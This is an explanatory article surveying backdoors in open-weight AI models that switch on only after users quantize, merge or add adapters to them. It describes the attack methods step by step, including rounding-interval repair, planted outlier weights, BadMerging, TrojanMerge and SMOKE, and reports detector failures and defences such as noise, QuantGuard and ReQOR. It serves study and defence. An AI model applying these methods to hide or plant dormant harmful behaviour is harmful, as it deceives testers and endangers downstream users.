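# Backdoors that activate when an AI model is quantized, merged or given an adapter

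## What is a backdoor that waits for a model to be changed?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is harmful behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into it and that normal use does not reveal. Usually, the model works properly until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it does what the attacker wants. Since 2021, researchers have built backdoors with the extra condition that the harmful behaviour appears only after someone alters the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. These alterations are routine, such as rounding the weights to save memory, combining them with the weights of other models, or attaching a small add-on that gives the model a new skill. An attacker can therefore publish a model that passes its tests as released but misbehaves after a user makes one of these changes.

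The problem concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Their main source is Hugging Face, a website (a "hub") where developers publish models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025.

### From the hub to the user's machine

Suppose a developer takes an open base model with seven billion weights, trains it further on programming problems (fine-tuning), and uploads the result. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the file is about 14 gigabytes. A model as released, at 16 or 32 bits per weight, is called the full-precision model. The developer reports benchmark scores for this version, and a careful hub operator or customer may run safety tests and a backdoor detector on it.

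One user's graphics card has 8 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the model, so the user quantizes the model by storing each weight as one of a few allowed values. This takes no expertise. Hugging Face's documentation page *bitsandbytes* shows how to do it with one setting while the model loads, and states that 8-bit quantization halves memory use. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for the same software gives a 75% reduction at 4 bits, which would shrink the invented model to about 3.5 gigabytes. A second user likes the model's programming but wants better mathematics, and merges it with a mathematics model built on the same base. A third attaches an adapter that a stranger trained to make the model write in a legal style. All three read the same test results before downloading the model, but each runs an altered version of the file that was tested.

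Developers often change popular models in these ways. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation labels derived models as adapters, merges, quantized versions or fine-tunes. Alibaba says its Qwen family has more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 descendants of one IBM language model. Of the 18 that developers made directly from it, 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized versions. Merges are much rarer in their data, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, count over 160 merged derivatives of a single Qwen model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters.

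The person who changes a model is often not the person who runs it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's base models. An honest intermediary could therefore unknowingly activate a backdoor by quantizing an attacker's model, then republish the harmful version under a name that users trust.

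### The three changes

Quantization is rounding. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, give one description that fits several popular methods. The software splits the weights into blocks and finds the largest absolute value in each block, the scale *s*. It divides every weight in the block by *s* and replaces the result with the nearest entry *α* from a fixed list of allowed values between −1 and 1. When the model runs, it uses

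*rounded weight* = *s* × *α*

in place of the original. Suppose a block holds the weights 0.80, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.05, and the allowed values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The scale is 0.80, and the block becomes 0.80, 0.40, 0 and 0. Note that any second weight between 0.20 and 0.60 would also have ended up at 0.40. Many different full-precision models collapse into the same quantized model, which leaves an attacker some freedom to choose among them. Real methods use a finer list (8 bits can encode 256 values, 4 bits only 16), so each weight moves less than in this example, but billions of weights move at once.

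Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model without further training. The usual recipe works with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base, and the merged model is

*merged weights* = *base weights* + *λ*₁ × *task vector*₁ + *λ*₂ × *task vector*₂ + …

where each *λ* is a merging coefficient that the user picks. If a certain weight is 1.00 in the base, 1.20 in the programming model and 0.90 in the mathematics model, the task vectors hold +0.20 and −0.10 at that position. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 1.05, a value that none of the three models had. The released programming model is the special case in which its own coefficient is 1 and the other is 0. A weighted average lowers the first and raises the second, as Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, work out, so it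 shrinks the attacker's contribution and adds somebody else's. (More elaborate methods also drop or rescale parts of each task vector first.)

A LoRA adapter leaves the base weights alone and adds a correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the model computes with

*W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as *W* but takes far fewer numbers to store, because its rank is low. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights; a correction of rank 16 needs about 131,000, under 1% of that. Users can keep the adapter as a separate small file or fold it into the base permanently. *Merging* is ambiguous here: the course page *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) uses "merged model" for a base with one adapter folded in, which is different from combining several fine-tuned models with task vectors.

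### Triggers, and four cases that are easy to confuse

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) traces the worry about downloaded models to BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker could distribute a backdoored image classifier and trigger it later. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training images and labels those images with a class the attacker chooses. A face-recognition system with such a backdoor might identify everyone correctly except a person wearing a certain pair of glasses. Researchers report the model's accuracy on normal inputs, which should hardly drop, and the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted.

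The

 word "backdoor" covers several kinds of attack when people change a model's weights after release. In most quantization attacks on language models, quantization alone activates the backdoor. Egashira and colleagues' models, for instance, behave well as released but insert a brand name into their answers once a user has quantized them, with no trigger in the input. Other attacks need both the change and a trigger. Chen and colleagues built a language model that refuses harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present, but after a merge, the trigger makes it comply. They call this a merging-conditional backdoor and distinguish it from the merging-resistant kind, such as the BadMerging attack on image classifiers. A merging-resistant backdoor already works in the released model and is designed to keep working after the merge, when other models' task vectors might dilute the harmful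 behaviour. In adapter attacks, the base model can be entirely clean and the adapter contains the backdoor.

| Case | Before the change | After the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change switches the behaviour on | Harmless on all inputs | Misbehaves without any trigger | Quantization attack of Egashira and colleagues |
| The change makes the trigger work | Harmless, even with the trigger | Misbehaves when the trigger appears | Merging-conditional backdoor of Chen and colleagues |
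| The backdoor survives the change | Misbehaves when the trigger appears | Misbehaves when the trigger appears | BadMerging |
| An adapter brings the backdoor | Clean base model | Misbehaves when the trigger appears | Backdoored LoRA adapter |

The term "quantization-conditioned backdoor" covers harmful behaviour that is absent at full precision but appears after quantization, so it includes the quantization attacks in the first two rows.

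These differences affect what testing can catch. A good enough test of the released file could catch a backdoor that survives merging, because the behaviour is already there. If the behaviour appears only after the model is changed, no test of the released model's outputs can catch it, although traces of it may be visible in the weights. To test an adapter, the tester has to run it with the base model. An attack without a trigger reaches every user who quantizes the model, but any of them might notice it. Adding a trigger keeps the behaviour rare, but the attacker then has to get the trigger into a victim's input.

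### What the attacker controls

These attacks share most of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. Tian and colleagues describe it in terms of three parties: a malicious trainer, a tester who examines the model as submitted, and a deployer who downloads, compresses and uses it. The trainer has full control of the weights until release and none afterwards. The deployer chooses the transformation method and all its settings. In this scenario, the deployer checks the compressed model's accuracy and finds it satisfactory, but relies on the tester for security.

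The attacker can guess more in some papers than in others. Tian and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the deployer will use the standard 8-bit tool in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, but not which images the deployer will use for calibration. Egashira and colleagues' attacker studies the quantization methods in popular libraries and targets several of them at once. Zhan and colleagues' attacker does not even know whether users will quantize the model, merge it or prune it (delete some of its weights), and so has to prepare for all three.

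Merging seems the hardest case for an attacker, because the result also depends on other people's models. An earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, avoids this by assuming that the attacker supplies every model in the merge, which Chen and colleagues consider less realistic. In their attack, the attacker controls one model and knows that the others will come from the same base model, but not which models they will be or how they will be merged.

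### The first attacks, on image classifiers

The idea comes from work on small image classifiers in 2021, when models were usually quantized to fit on a phone or a sensor. Tian and colleagues showed that either quantization or pruning could activate a backdoor, with success rates above 90% in most settings. *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021) reported a success rate of nearly 100% for a trigger that did nothing at full precision.

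Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) found in *Qu-ANTI-zation* that ordinary rounding errors don't create a large enough gap between the behavior of the full-precision and quantized models. Across 40 classifiers with conventional backdoors, quantization shifted the attack success rate by only about 10 percentage points on average, so an attacker has to train for a bigger gap. Their attack adapts quantization-aware training, in which developers simulate the rounding during training so that the quantized model stays close to the full-precision one. The attack simulates the rounding too, but it trains the full-precision model to answer correctly and its simulated quantized copies, at several bit-widths, to do what the attacker wants.

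They used this method for three kinds of attack. The indiscriminate attack makes the model useless after quantization. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an attacked ResNet18 classifier got 93.2% of test images right at 32 bits but only 10.0% at 8 bits, the same as random guessing. A clean ResNet18 stayed at 93.6%. The targeted attack causes errors on only one class or one image. In one ResNet18, accuracy on the chosen class fell from 98.9% to zero at 8 bits, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at about 92%.

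The third aim was a backdoor with a trigger. In ResNet18, the attack success rate rose from 11.3% at full precision to 99.2% at 8 bits. (A model without a backdoor should score close to 11.3%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the attacker's target class anyway.) In some models, the backdoor was not fully dormant before quantization. In VGG16, another classifier, the success rate was already 29.3% at full precision, hardly moved at 8 bits, and reached 96.2% only at 4 bits, so a user's choice of bit-width could decide whether the attack worked. The way the quantizer set its ranges also mattered. An attack prepared for a separate range for each filter in a layer also worked when the user applied one range to the whole layer, but an attack prepared for one range did not work with separate ranges. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated the backdoor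 and again found it dormant at 32 bits and successful more than 90% of the time at 8.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) thought that training both behaviours at once was unstable, so in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* they split the work into two steps. They trained an ordinary backdoor into the model, then trained it out of the full-precision weights while preserving it in the quantized version. Standard conversion with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, reactivated the backdoor, and attacks then had a success rate close to 100%. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the full-precision models. Google's team confirmed that no adjustment to TensorFlow Lite would fix this, because the cause is the general design of quantization after training.

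Ma and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the weights before quantizing as a defence. But against Hong and colleagues' backdoor, noise as large as the rounding errors left the success rate at about 99%, and only fine-tuning the whole model removed the backdoor. The attacks are built differently enough that both findings may well be right. Egashira and colleagues later adapted Ma and colleagues' two-step method to language models.

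## How can rounding a model's weights switch on hidden behaviour?

Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value, discarding the small difference between the two. An attacker can therefore train a model whose good behaviour depends on these differences, so that rounding removes the good behaviour. Egashira and colleagues do this to language models in three steps.

### The attack step by step

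The attacker starts from an ordinary open-weight model and fine-tunes it on harmful examples, such as insecure code, mixed with normal examples that keep it useful. The result misbehaves both at full precision and after quantization. Next, the attacker quantizes this model and works out, for every weight, the interval of values that would round to the same stored value. In the last step, the repair, the attacker trains the full-precision model on good examples until it behaves well. After each update, any weight that has left its interval goes back to the nearest edge. (The technical name is projected gradient descent.)

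The intervals are easy to compute. As before, *s* is the block's scale and *α* is the allowed value that the quantizer picked for a weight. If *α*₋ and *α*₊ are the allowed values just below and just above *α*, then every weight *w* with

*s* × (*α*₋ + *α*) / 2 < *w* < *s* × (*α* + *α*₊) / 2

rounds to *α*, because the two ends lie halfway to its neighbours. The lowest and highest allowed values have a neighbour on only one side, and there the outer end is *s* × *α* itself.

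In the earlier rounding example, the allowed values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the block's largest weight is 0.80. A weight of 0.35 in the malicious model becomes 0.40 when quantized, as does any weight in the interval from 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 to 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The repair can therefore move this weight from 0.35 to 0.22, and the quantized model will still use 0.40. The largest weight must not change, because it sets the scale. If it rose to 1.00, the interval for *α* = 0.5 would start at 0.25, and the repaired weight of 0.22 would round to zero.

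If every weight stays in its interval and every scale stays fixed, the repaired model quantizes to exactly the same numbers as the malicious one. The repair therefore can't weaken the hidden behaviour in the quantized model, however long it runs. The intervals aren't guaranteed to leave enough room for a well-behaved full-precision model, but they did in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker general point, that two models can quantize identically and still behave differently at full precision. The proof moves one weight inside its interval, which changes the full-precision output but not the quantized model.

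The attack depends on the projection back into the intervals. On StarCoder-1b, a small programming model, the attacked full-precision version wrote secure code at least 53.2 percentage points more often than any of its quantized versions. When Egashira and colleagues left the projection out, the gap was −3.6 points, so the repair had removed the malicious behaviour from the quantized models too. Ma and colleagues' earlier method for image classifiers also has a penalty term that ties the quantized model to the malicious one. Adding that term to the StarCoder-1b attack raised the gap only to 56.9 points and lengthened the repair from about an hour and a half to 41 hours.

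An attacker who doesn't know which quantization method a user will choose can compute the intervals for several methods and keep only the overlap. Suppose a second method also allows −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. It would still store the 0.35 weight as 0.40, but it rounds only values between 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.40. The repair must then stay within that narrower range, which rules out 0.22.

### What the quantized models did

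Egashira and colleagues attacked three rounding methods at once: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and FP4 and NF4, which both use 4 bits but allow different values. For the secure-code test, a program checked the models' code for the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the attack had trained on. For the other two tests, the models answered 1,500 ordinary instructions. The researchers counted answers that mentioned McDonald's in one test and answers that refused a harmless request with a plausible excuse in the other.

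| Model and measure | Original | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Phi-2, secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-2b, brand mentions | 0% | 0.13% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2b, refusals | 0.20% | 0.73% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |

Before quantization, the attacked model does better than the original on both programming measures, which would make it more attractive to download. Ordinary benchmarks also reveal little of the attack after quantization. Phi-2 scored 48.7% on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, at full precision and 43.6% with LLM.int8(), and a user might well attribute the drop to normal rounding error. Safety training did not prevent the attack either. In Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft had trained for safety, brand mentions rose from 0.27%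 to 72.3%.

The attack opened a wider gap in Phi-2 (up to 80.1 points) than in StarCoder-1b (up to 56.3). Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weights. An interval's width is proportional to *s*, so one large weight widens the intervals of all the others in its block. Phi-2 has more large weights, and its intervals are almost twice as wide. Two models are weak evidence, since they differ in many other ways, but the formula does predict this effect. It also suggests that developers could keep weights small during training as a precaution.

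Later attacks used the same intervals with different training. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) describes Q-Misalign, an attack that produces models that refuse harmful requests until they are quantized and then comply with at least 90% of them. It concentrates its changes in weights that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. After further fine-tuning, one such model still complied with 65% of harmful requests once quantized, compared with 29% for the method of Egashira and colleagues. In a longer run of five passes over the data, both fell to about 10%. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that trains directly for a large gap between the probabilities of good and harmful answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised brand mentions after quantization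 to 69–76%, compared with 23–25% for the older method.

The hidden behaviour can also be a mistranslation or an unrequested tool call. Dardini and colleagues attacked models that translate English military messages into Ukrainian. At full precision the models never confused friend and foe in testing, but after quantization they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic and quite uniform, which probably made the swap easier to learn. *AGENTQ* (2026) applied the idea to an agent, a model that calls outside tools. When asked to calculate a return on investment, the full-precision agent made only the one call it needed, while the NF4 version also sent unrequested calls to a diagnostics tool in all ten runs. A trigger phrase in the prompt made no difference, so quantization alone activated the behaviour. However, the ten runs used no randomness, so they amount to little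 more than one observation.

### Formats that choose their own scales

These attacks need the exact intervals, but many users run formats for which nobody can compute them. The most popular of these formats are the k-quants of GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs for running models locally. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models by 2025. A k-quant divides weights into groups of 16 or 32. For each group, it tries many slightly different scales and keeps the one with the smallest total rounding error. The scale therefore depends on every weight in the group, so moving one weight can shift the intervals of all the others, even if the largest weight is frozen.

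The attack in *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) gives up the guarantee that stored values stay the same. It lets each weight move only between its original value and its stored value, a range equal to the quantization error. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.35 with a stored value of 0.40 could move anywhere from 0.35 to 0.40, whereas the exact interval ran from 0.20 to 0.60. Moving a weight this way reduces its rounding error, so the quantizer usually, but not always, produces the same stored value. The attack also freezes the largest and smallest weight in each group, along with the groups that set scales for their neighbours. A 5-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the brand in 84.6% of answers with this freezing and in 1.7% without it.

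The smaller intervals were enough. Where both kinds can be computed, as with LLM.int8() and NF4, the smaller ones are three to four times narrower than the exact ones, and the repair is a little less thorough. When the attacker targets several formats, their intervals may not overlap. For example, if one format stores 0.35 as 0.40 and another stores it as 0.33, the two formats permit changes only in opposite directions. The attack then widens the intervals by a rule of thumb, which makes it somewhat less reliable.

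With that adjustment, a single Llama 3.1 8B model could carry a backdoor for nine k-quant formats at once. The full-precision and quantized models differed by up to 88.7 points for secure code, 85.0 for brand mentions and 30.1 for refusals, depending on the format. For brand mentions, the smallest difference was only 23.0 points. Finer rounding didn't protect the model. When the attack targeted the 6-bit format alone, secure code fell from 100% to 19.0%.

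The attack only partly worked on GPTQ, which uses sample data to decide how to round. The share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6% on a small Qwen model, but brand mentions barely rose, reaching 1.1%. Users of GPTQ and similar methods therefore had some protection for about a year, at least against the published attacks.

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works on GPTQ, AWQ (another method that uses sample data) and GGUF's I-quants. The attacker plants a few very large weights, called outliers, and does not need to keep weights inside intervals. Take a block of 0.80, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.05 and replace the 0.80 with 8.00. The scale is now 8.00, so the five allowed values from before become −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Everything between −2 and 2 rounds to zero, including the other three weights. More sophisticated methods set their scales differently,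 but many of them share this weakness. The attacker knows in advance which weights will become zero, and can build a model that behaves well with them and badly without them.

### Adding noise

Ma and colleagues' defence for image classifiers, adding random noise to the weights before quantizing, also works against the interval attacks. The repair tends to push weights towards the edges of their intervals, where a small change can move them outside. If noise moves the repaired weight in the example from 0.22 to 0.19, it rounds to zero instead of the value the attacker wanted. The full-precision model hardly changes, since its good behaviour doesn't depend on these exact boundaries.

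Egashira and colleagues tested adding noise to Phi-2's weights before quantizing the model with LLM.int8(). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raised the share of the quantized model's code that was secure only from 18.5% to 32.6%. At 0.001, the share was 97.5%, about the same as at full precision, and benchmark scores stayed about the same. At 0.01, the code was also secure, but the model's HumanEval score fell from 43.6% to 13.8%.

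So the noise has to be about right, and the right amount varies by model. In the GGUF experiments, 0.001 worked best for Qwen2.5-3B, but for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 did some damage. The researchers found these levels by trying several and measuring the attack each time. A user who only suspects a download can't do the same, because they have no known attack to measure.

### Repairing the quantized model

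Researchers published more targeted defences in 2026. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) describes QVec, which treats the whole change in the weights from full precision to quantized as a harmful task vector and corrects the weights in the opposite direction. FlipGuard, from Zheng, Du and colleagues, alters the weights with the largest rounding errors. The same team's *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (2026) describes QuantGuard, which learns which way to round critical weights so that the stored values no longer match those the attacker planned for. In the team's tests on six language models, QuantGuard reduced attack success to about the level of a clean model.

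ReQOR, which Seo, Park and Park (2026) present in *ReQOR*, leaves the rounding alone and corrects what each layer computes. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and records the input *x* that each layer receives. It then feeds the same input to the full-precision version of that layer and takes the difference:

*c*(*x*) = *full-precision output* − *quantized output*

Using the same input for both matters, because otherwise errors from earlier layers would mix with the layer's own. The method then finds the directions in which these differences are largest and restores the full-precision output along them:

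*repaired output* = *quantized output* + *P* × *c*(*x*)

where *P* keeps only the part of *c*(*x*) that lies in the chosen directions. For a linear layer, the correction fits into a small low-rank add-on, much like a LoRA adapter, so the user doesn't have to keep the full-precision model in memory. With 32 directions per layer, average memory use rose from 2.81 to 2.90 gigabytes. Restoring every observed direction took 4.90, which gives up a good part of the saving that quantization was for.

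Harmless prompts can reveal where a backdoor sits because these backdoors act on every input. Seo and colleagues found that in attacked models the differences are larger than normal and concentrated in a few directions. In one test, the attack succeeded 76% of the time. Restoring the 32 main directions cut that to zero, while restoring 32 random ones left it at 64%.

The table compares the defences on Qwen2.5-3B under Song and colleagues' attack, where success means the model complies with a harmful request. The change in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, is relative to the undefended quantized model and is averaged over several attacks. The last column shows the average result for the outlier attack over the eight setups in which it worked.

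| Defence | Tuned by measuring the attack? | Attack success | MMLU change (points) | Outlier attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.22% | – | 68.17% |
| Noise of 0.001 | Yes | 0.22% | −0.51 | 58.67% |
| QVec | Yes | 0.00% | −5.55 | 65.58% |
| FlipGuard | Yes | 22.67% | −2.86 | – |
| QuantGuard | No | 0.22% | +0.44 | 69.42% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | No | 2.44% | +1.74 | 6.92% |
| ReQOR, all directions | No | 0.00% | +2.97 | 0.33% |

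Well-chosen noise and QuantGuard do about as well as ReQOR against the interval attacks in most settings. QuantGuard did worse on one Gemma model, which it left complying with 63% of harmful requests, and ReQOR did worse on one small Qwen model, which it left with a refusal rate of about 11%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to QVec and FlipGuard, because Seo and colleagues ran each at one fixed setting, while both methods normally select their settings by monitoring the attack success rate.

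The methods differ much more clearly against the outlier attack. QuantGuard can change which allowed value a weight gets, but after an outlier has stretched the scale, there may be no useful value nearby. Noise of 0.001 presumably fails for a similar reason, since it is too small to move a weight out of an interval that is now very wide. ReQOR bypasses the scale by restoring the full-precision layer's output.

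That strength depends on the full-precision model being benign, because ReQOR has no other reference. If the released model already contains an ordinary backdoor with a trigger, ReQOR has no basis for removing it, and might even restore a backdoor that rounding had weakened. The same is probably true of QVec, which computes its correction from the same pair of models. Seo and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem and excluded one attacked Gemma model from their averages because it already complied with two thirds of harmful requests at full precision. A defender would therefore need to check the released model separately before using it as the standard for the repair. No one has yet tested ReQOR against an attacker who expects it and trains the model so that the differences hardly show on harmless prompts.

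## How do backdoors spread through merged models and shared adapters?

Merging weakens most backdoors. The simplest method often uses a merging coefficient of 0.3, so less than a third of the attacker's change reaches the merged model. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested four older attacks on image classifiers. The BadNets backdoor in the released model worked on every triggered image, but after a merge with five clean models it worked on 5% or fewer. Dynamic Backdoor survived merging best, but its success rate still fell from 100% to between 3% and 28%, depending on the merging method and the attacker's task. Arora and colleagues proposed using merging to clean backdoored models.

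An attacker can either make the backdoor robust enough to survive the dilution or build one that stays dormant until the merge.

### Backdoors that survive a merge

BadMerging takes the first route. Its backdoor already works on 100% of triggered images in the released model, so merging doesn't create it.

The attack targets classifiers built on CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers called features. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's features with those of each class name and picks the closest. People who fine-tune CLIP usually change only the half that processes images. The text half stays the same, so "stop sign" has the same features in all their models.

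Zhang and colleagues studied how the features of triggered images change with the attacker's merging coefficient. At 1, the features form a tight cluster that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. At 0, the attacker contributes nothing, and the features scatter according to what the images show. Between these values, the features shift gradually from one arrangement to the other. An attacker who can't choose the coefficient therefore needs a trigger that works across the whole range, from 0 to 1.

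For the 0 end, the attacker searches for a small image patch that makes the clean base model choose the target class. This exploits a weakness the base model already has. The real merged model will also contain other people's task vectors, but these hardly interfere, because task vectors for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions (their average cosine similarity was 0.042). For the 1 end, the attacker fine-tunes the released model so that the same patch works there too. To cover the values between, the training mixes the two models' features for each triggered image,

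*mixed features* = *p* × *attacker's features* + (1 − *p*) × *base features*

with a new random *p* each time, and adjusts the attacker's model until the mixture also lands in the target class. Without this feature-interpolation loss, both ends can lie inside the target class's region while a point between them lies outside, because the region's boundary is curved.

The table shows attack success when the attacker contributes a model for CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to a merge covering six tasks. Task arithmetic is the simple recipe with a coefficient of 0.3. TIES also trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts, and AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for each layer.

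| Attack | Released model | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 28.3% |
| BadMerging, patch from base model only | 0.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 23.2% |
| BadMerging, interpolation loss only | 100% | 21.8% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| BadMerging, complete | 100% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Neither half of the method is enough alone. Average accuracy on normal images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge by task arithmetic.

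These are on-task attacks, in which the target class belongs to the attacker's own task. In an off-task attack, the target class belongs to another contributor's task. For example, the attacker might supply the CIFAR100 model while someone else supplies a traffic-sign model, and the patch then makes the merged model classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. This works because everyone shares the same text features. The attacker needs the name of the class and a few pictures of it, but not the other person's model or data. Off-task attacks succeeded on 89% to nearly 100% of images across five merging methods. With eight tasks in the merge, both kinds of attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time.

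Two detectors failed to find the backdoor, although it is active from the start. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class that stands out. It treats scores above 2 as suspicious, but the backdoored models scored between 0.9 and 1.8, both before and after merging, and clean models scored between 0.9 and 1.5. MM-BD, a newer detector, also flagged nothing. A filter that examines incoming images missed 27–61% of triggered images, at a threshold that also rejected about a tenth of clean ones.

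Other defences change the merge itself. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) restricts it to a part of the weight space chosen with safety in mind. The defender has only the model files and doesn't know which of them is infected. The experiments used CLIP classifiers with a patch backdoor that was already active before merging, so they don't show whether the method would stop a dormant backdoor in a language model. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), which uses task-vector arithmetic to analyse attacks and defences, notes that pre-trained models can have "inherent triggers", weaknesses that act as backdoors though nobody planted them. BadMerging starts by finding one. A defence that only cleans the attacker's task vector would leave that weakness in the base model, and the table suggests that the patch alone would still work on a fifth to a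 half of images.

Zhang and colleagues tested only CLIP-like image classifiers and left text generation to future work. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models, again with a single malicious model whose backdoor passes into the merge. The attack was originally designed to produce fixed outputs, such as a wrong label. Chen and colleagues later adapted it to the harder goal of producing harmful answers to many different requests, with erratic results. A Llama-3.1-8B model merged by task arithmetic complied with 93% of triggered requests when it had one merging partner and 7% when it had two. With TIES, compliance stayed at 92%. The released model also complied with 62% of harmful requests that had no trigger, which even a basic safety test would reveal.

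### Backdoors that a merge switches on

In the second group of attacks, the released models are meant to look clean. MergeBackdoor splits a backdoor across models that are harmless on their own. The attacker has to supply every model in the merge.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, present TrojanMerge, which they tested on pairs of modified models and which needs no trigger. The attacker first works out a change to the weights, *D*, whose removal would stop the merged model from refusing harmful requests. They then subtract *D*₁ from one model and *D*₂ from the other, chosen so that

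(*D*₁ + *D*₂) / 2 = *D*

If *D* is 0.2 at some position, *D*₁ could be 0.5 and *D*₂ could be −0.1. Averaging the two models removes exactly *D*, although neither model alone has had *D* removed. The attacker also chooses *D*₁ and *D*₂ so that each model's internal response to harmful requests keeps its original direction, which is meant to keep the model refusing them.

On a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the merged models gave harmful answers to 72% (Llama 2), 81% (Llama 3) and 85% (Mistral), compared with 2%, 3% and 24% for merges of the unmodified models. However, the disguise was quite imperfect, because some models already gave many harmful answers before merging. One Llama 3 model did so for 23% of requests, up from 1%, and both Llama 2 models did so for more than 26%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 5 to 16 points, which might put people off downloading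 the models. Where they could choose the merging settings, Li and colleagues picked the ones that produced the most harm. When they scaled the combined task vector by 0.4, the Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers to only 20% of requests.

Li and colleagues also tried a defence by Hammoud and colleagues that uses safety data to choose the merging coefficients. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, and the user doesn't get a real merge, but the result should be about as safe as that model.

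SMOKE, the attack of Chen and colleagues, needs only one malicious model. Their explanation is geometric. Among all possible weight settings, there is a region in which the model refuses harmful requests even when the trigger is present. Merging moves the attacker's model to a new position:

*merged weights* = *attacker's weights* + *shift*

The shift from merging includes the other models' task vectors and any rescaling of the attacker's own. If this shift is never longer than a distance *ρ*, and the merged model ends up outside the safe region, the released model must have been within *ρ* of the region's boundary. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model that close to the boundary, so SMOKE deliberately trains it to be there.

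The attacker can't calculate the shift a merge will cause without knowing what the model will be merged with. SMOKE therefore uses invented shifts, each adjusted to suppress the backdoor as much as possible, and trains the model to obey the trigger after these shifts and refuse without them. When Chen and colleagues skipped the adjustment, the attack worked on at most 12.5% of requests after a real merge.

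Before merging, the backdoored Llama, Gemma and Qwen models refused all 120 test requests, with or without the trigger. After a merge with one or two ordinary models, they complied with 86–96% of triggered requests, counting any answer that didn't look like a refusal as compliance. GPT-5.4, used as a stricter judge, rated 72–86% of the answers harmful. Some merged models were also less safe without the trigger, which makes the attack easier to notice. After a TIES merge, Gemma gave harmful answers to about a third of untriggered requests, whereas Qwen gave none.

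The attacker would advertise the model as a safety specialist, and it performs like one on ordinary measures. Adding it to a merge of Llama models raised the safety score from 73.8% to 83.3%, while the coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%.

SMOKE is more robust to unknown merge partners than to dilution. By default, the experiments gave the attacker's task vector a coefficient of 1, which Chen and colleagues defend as realistic for a user who adds a safety model to an existing merge. When they averaged all the models equally, the attack worked on 92% of triggered requests with two models and 88% with three, but only 17% with four and 4% with five. BadMerging was designed for low coefficients, though for a much simpler kind of model.

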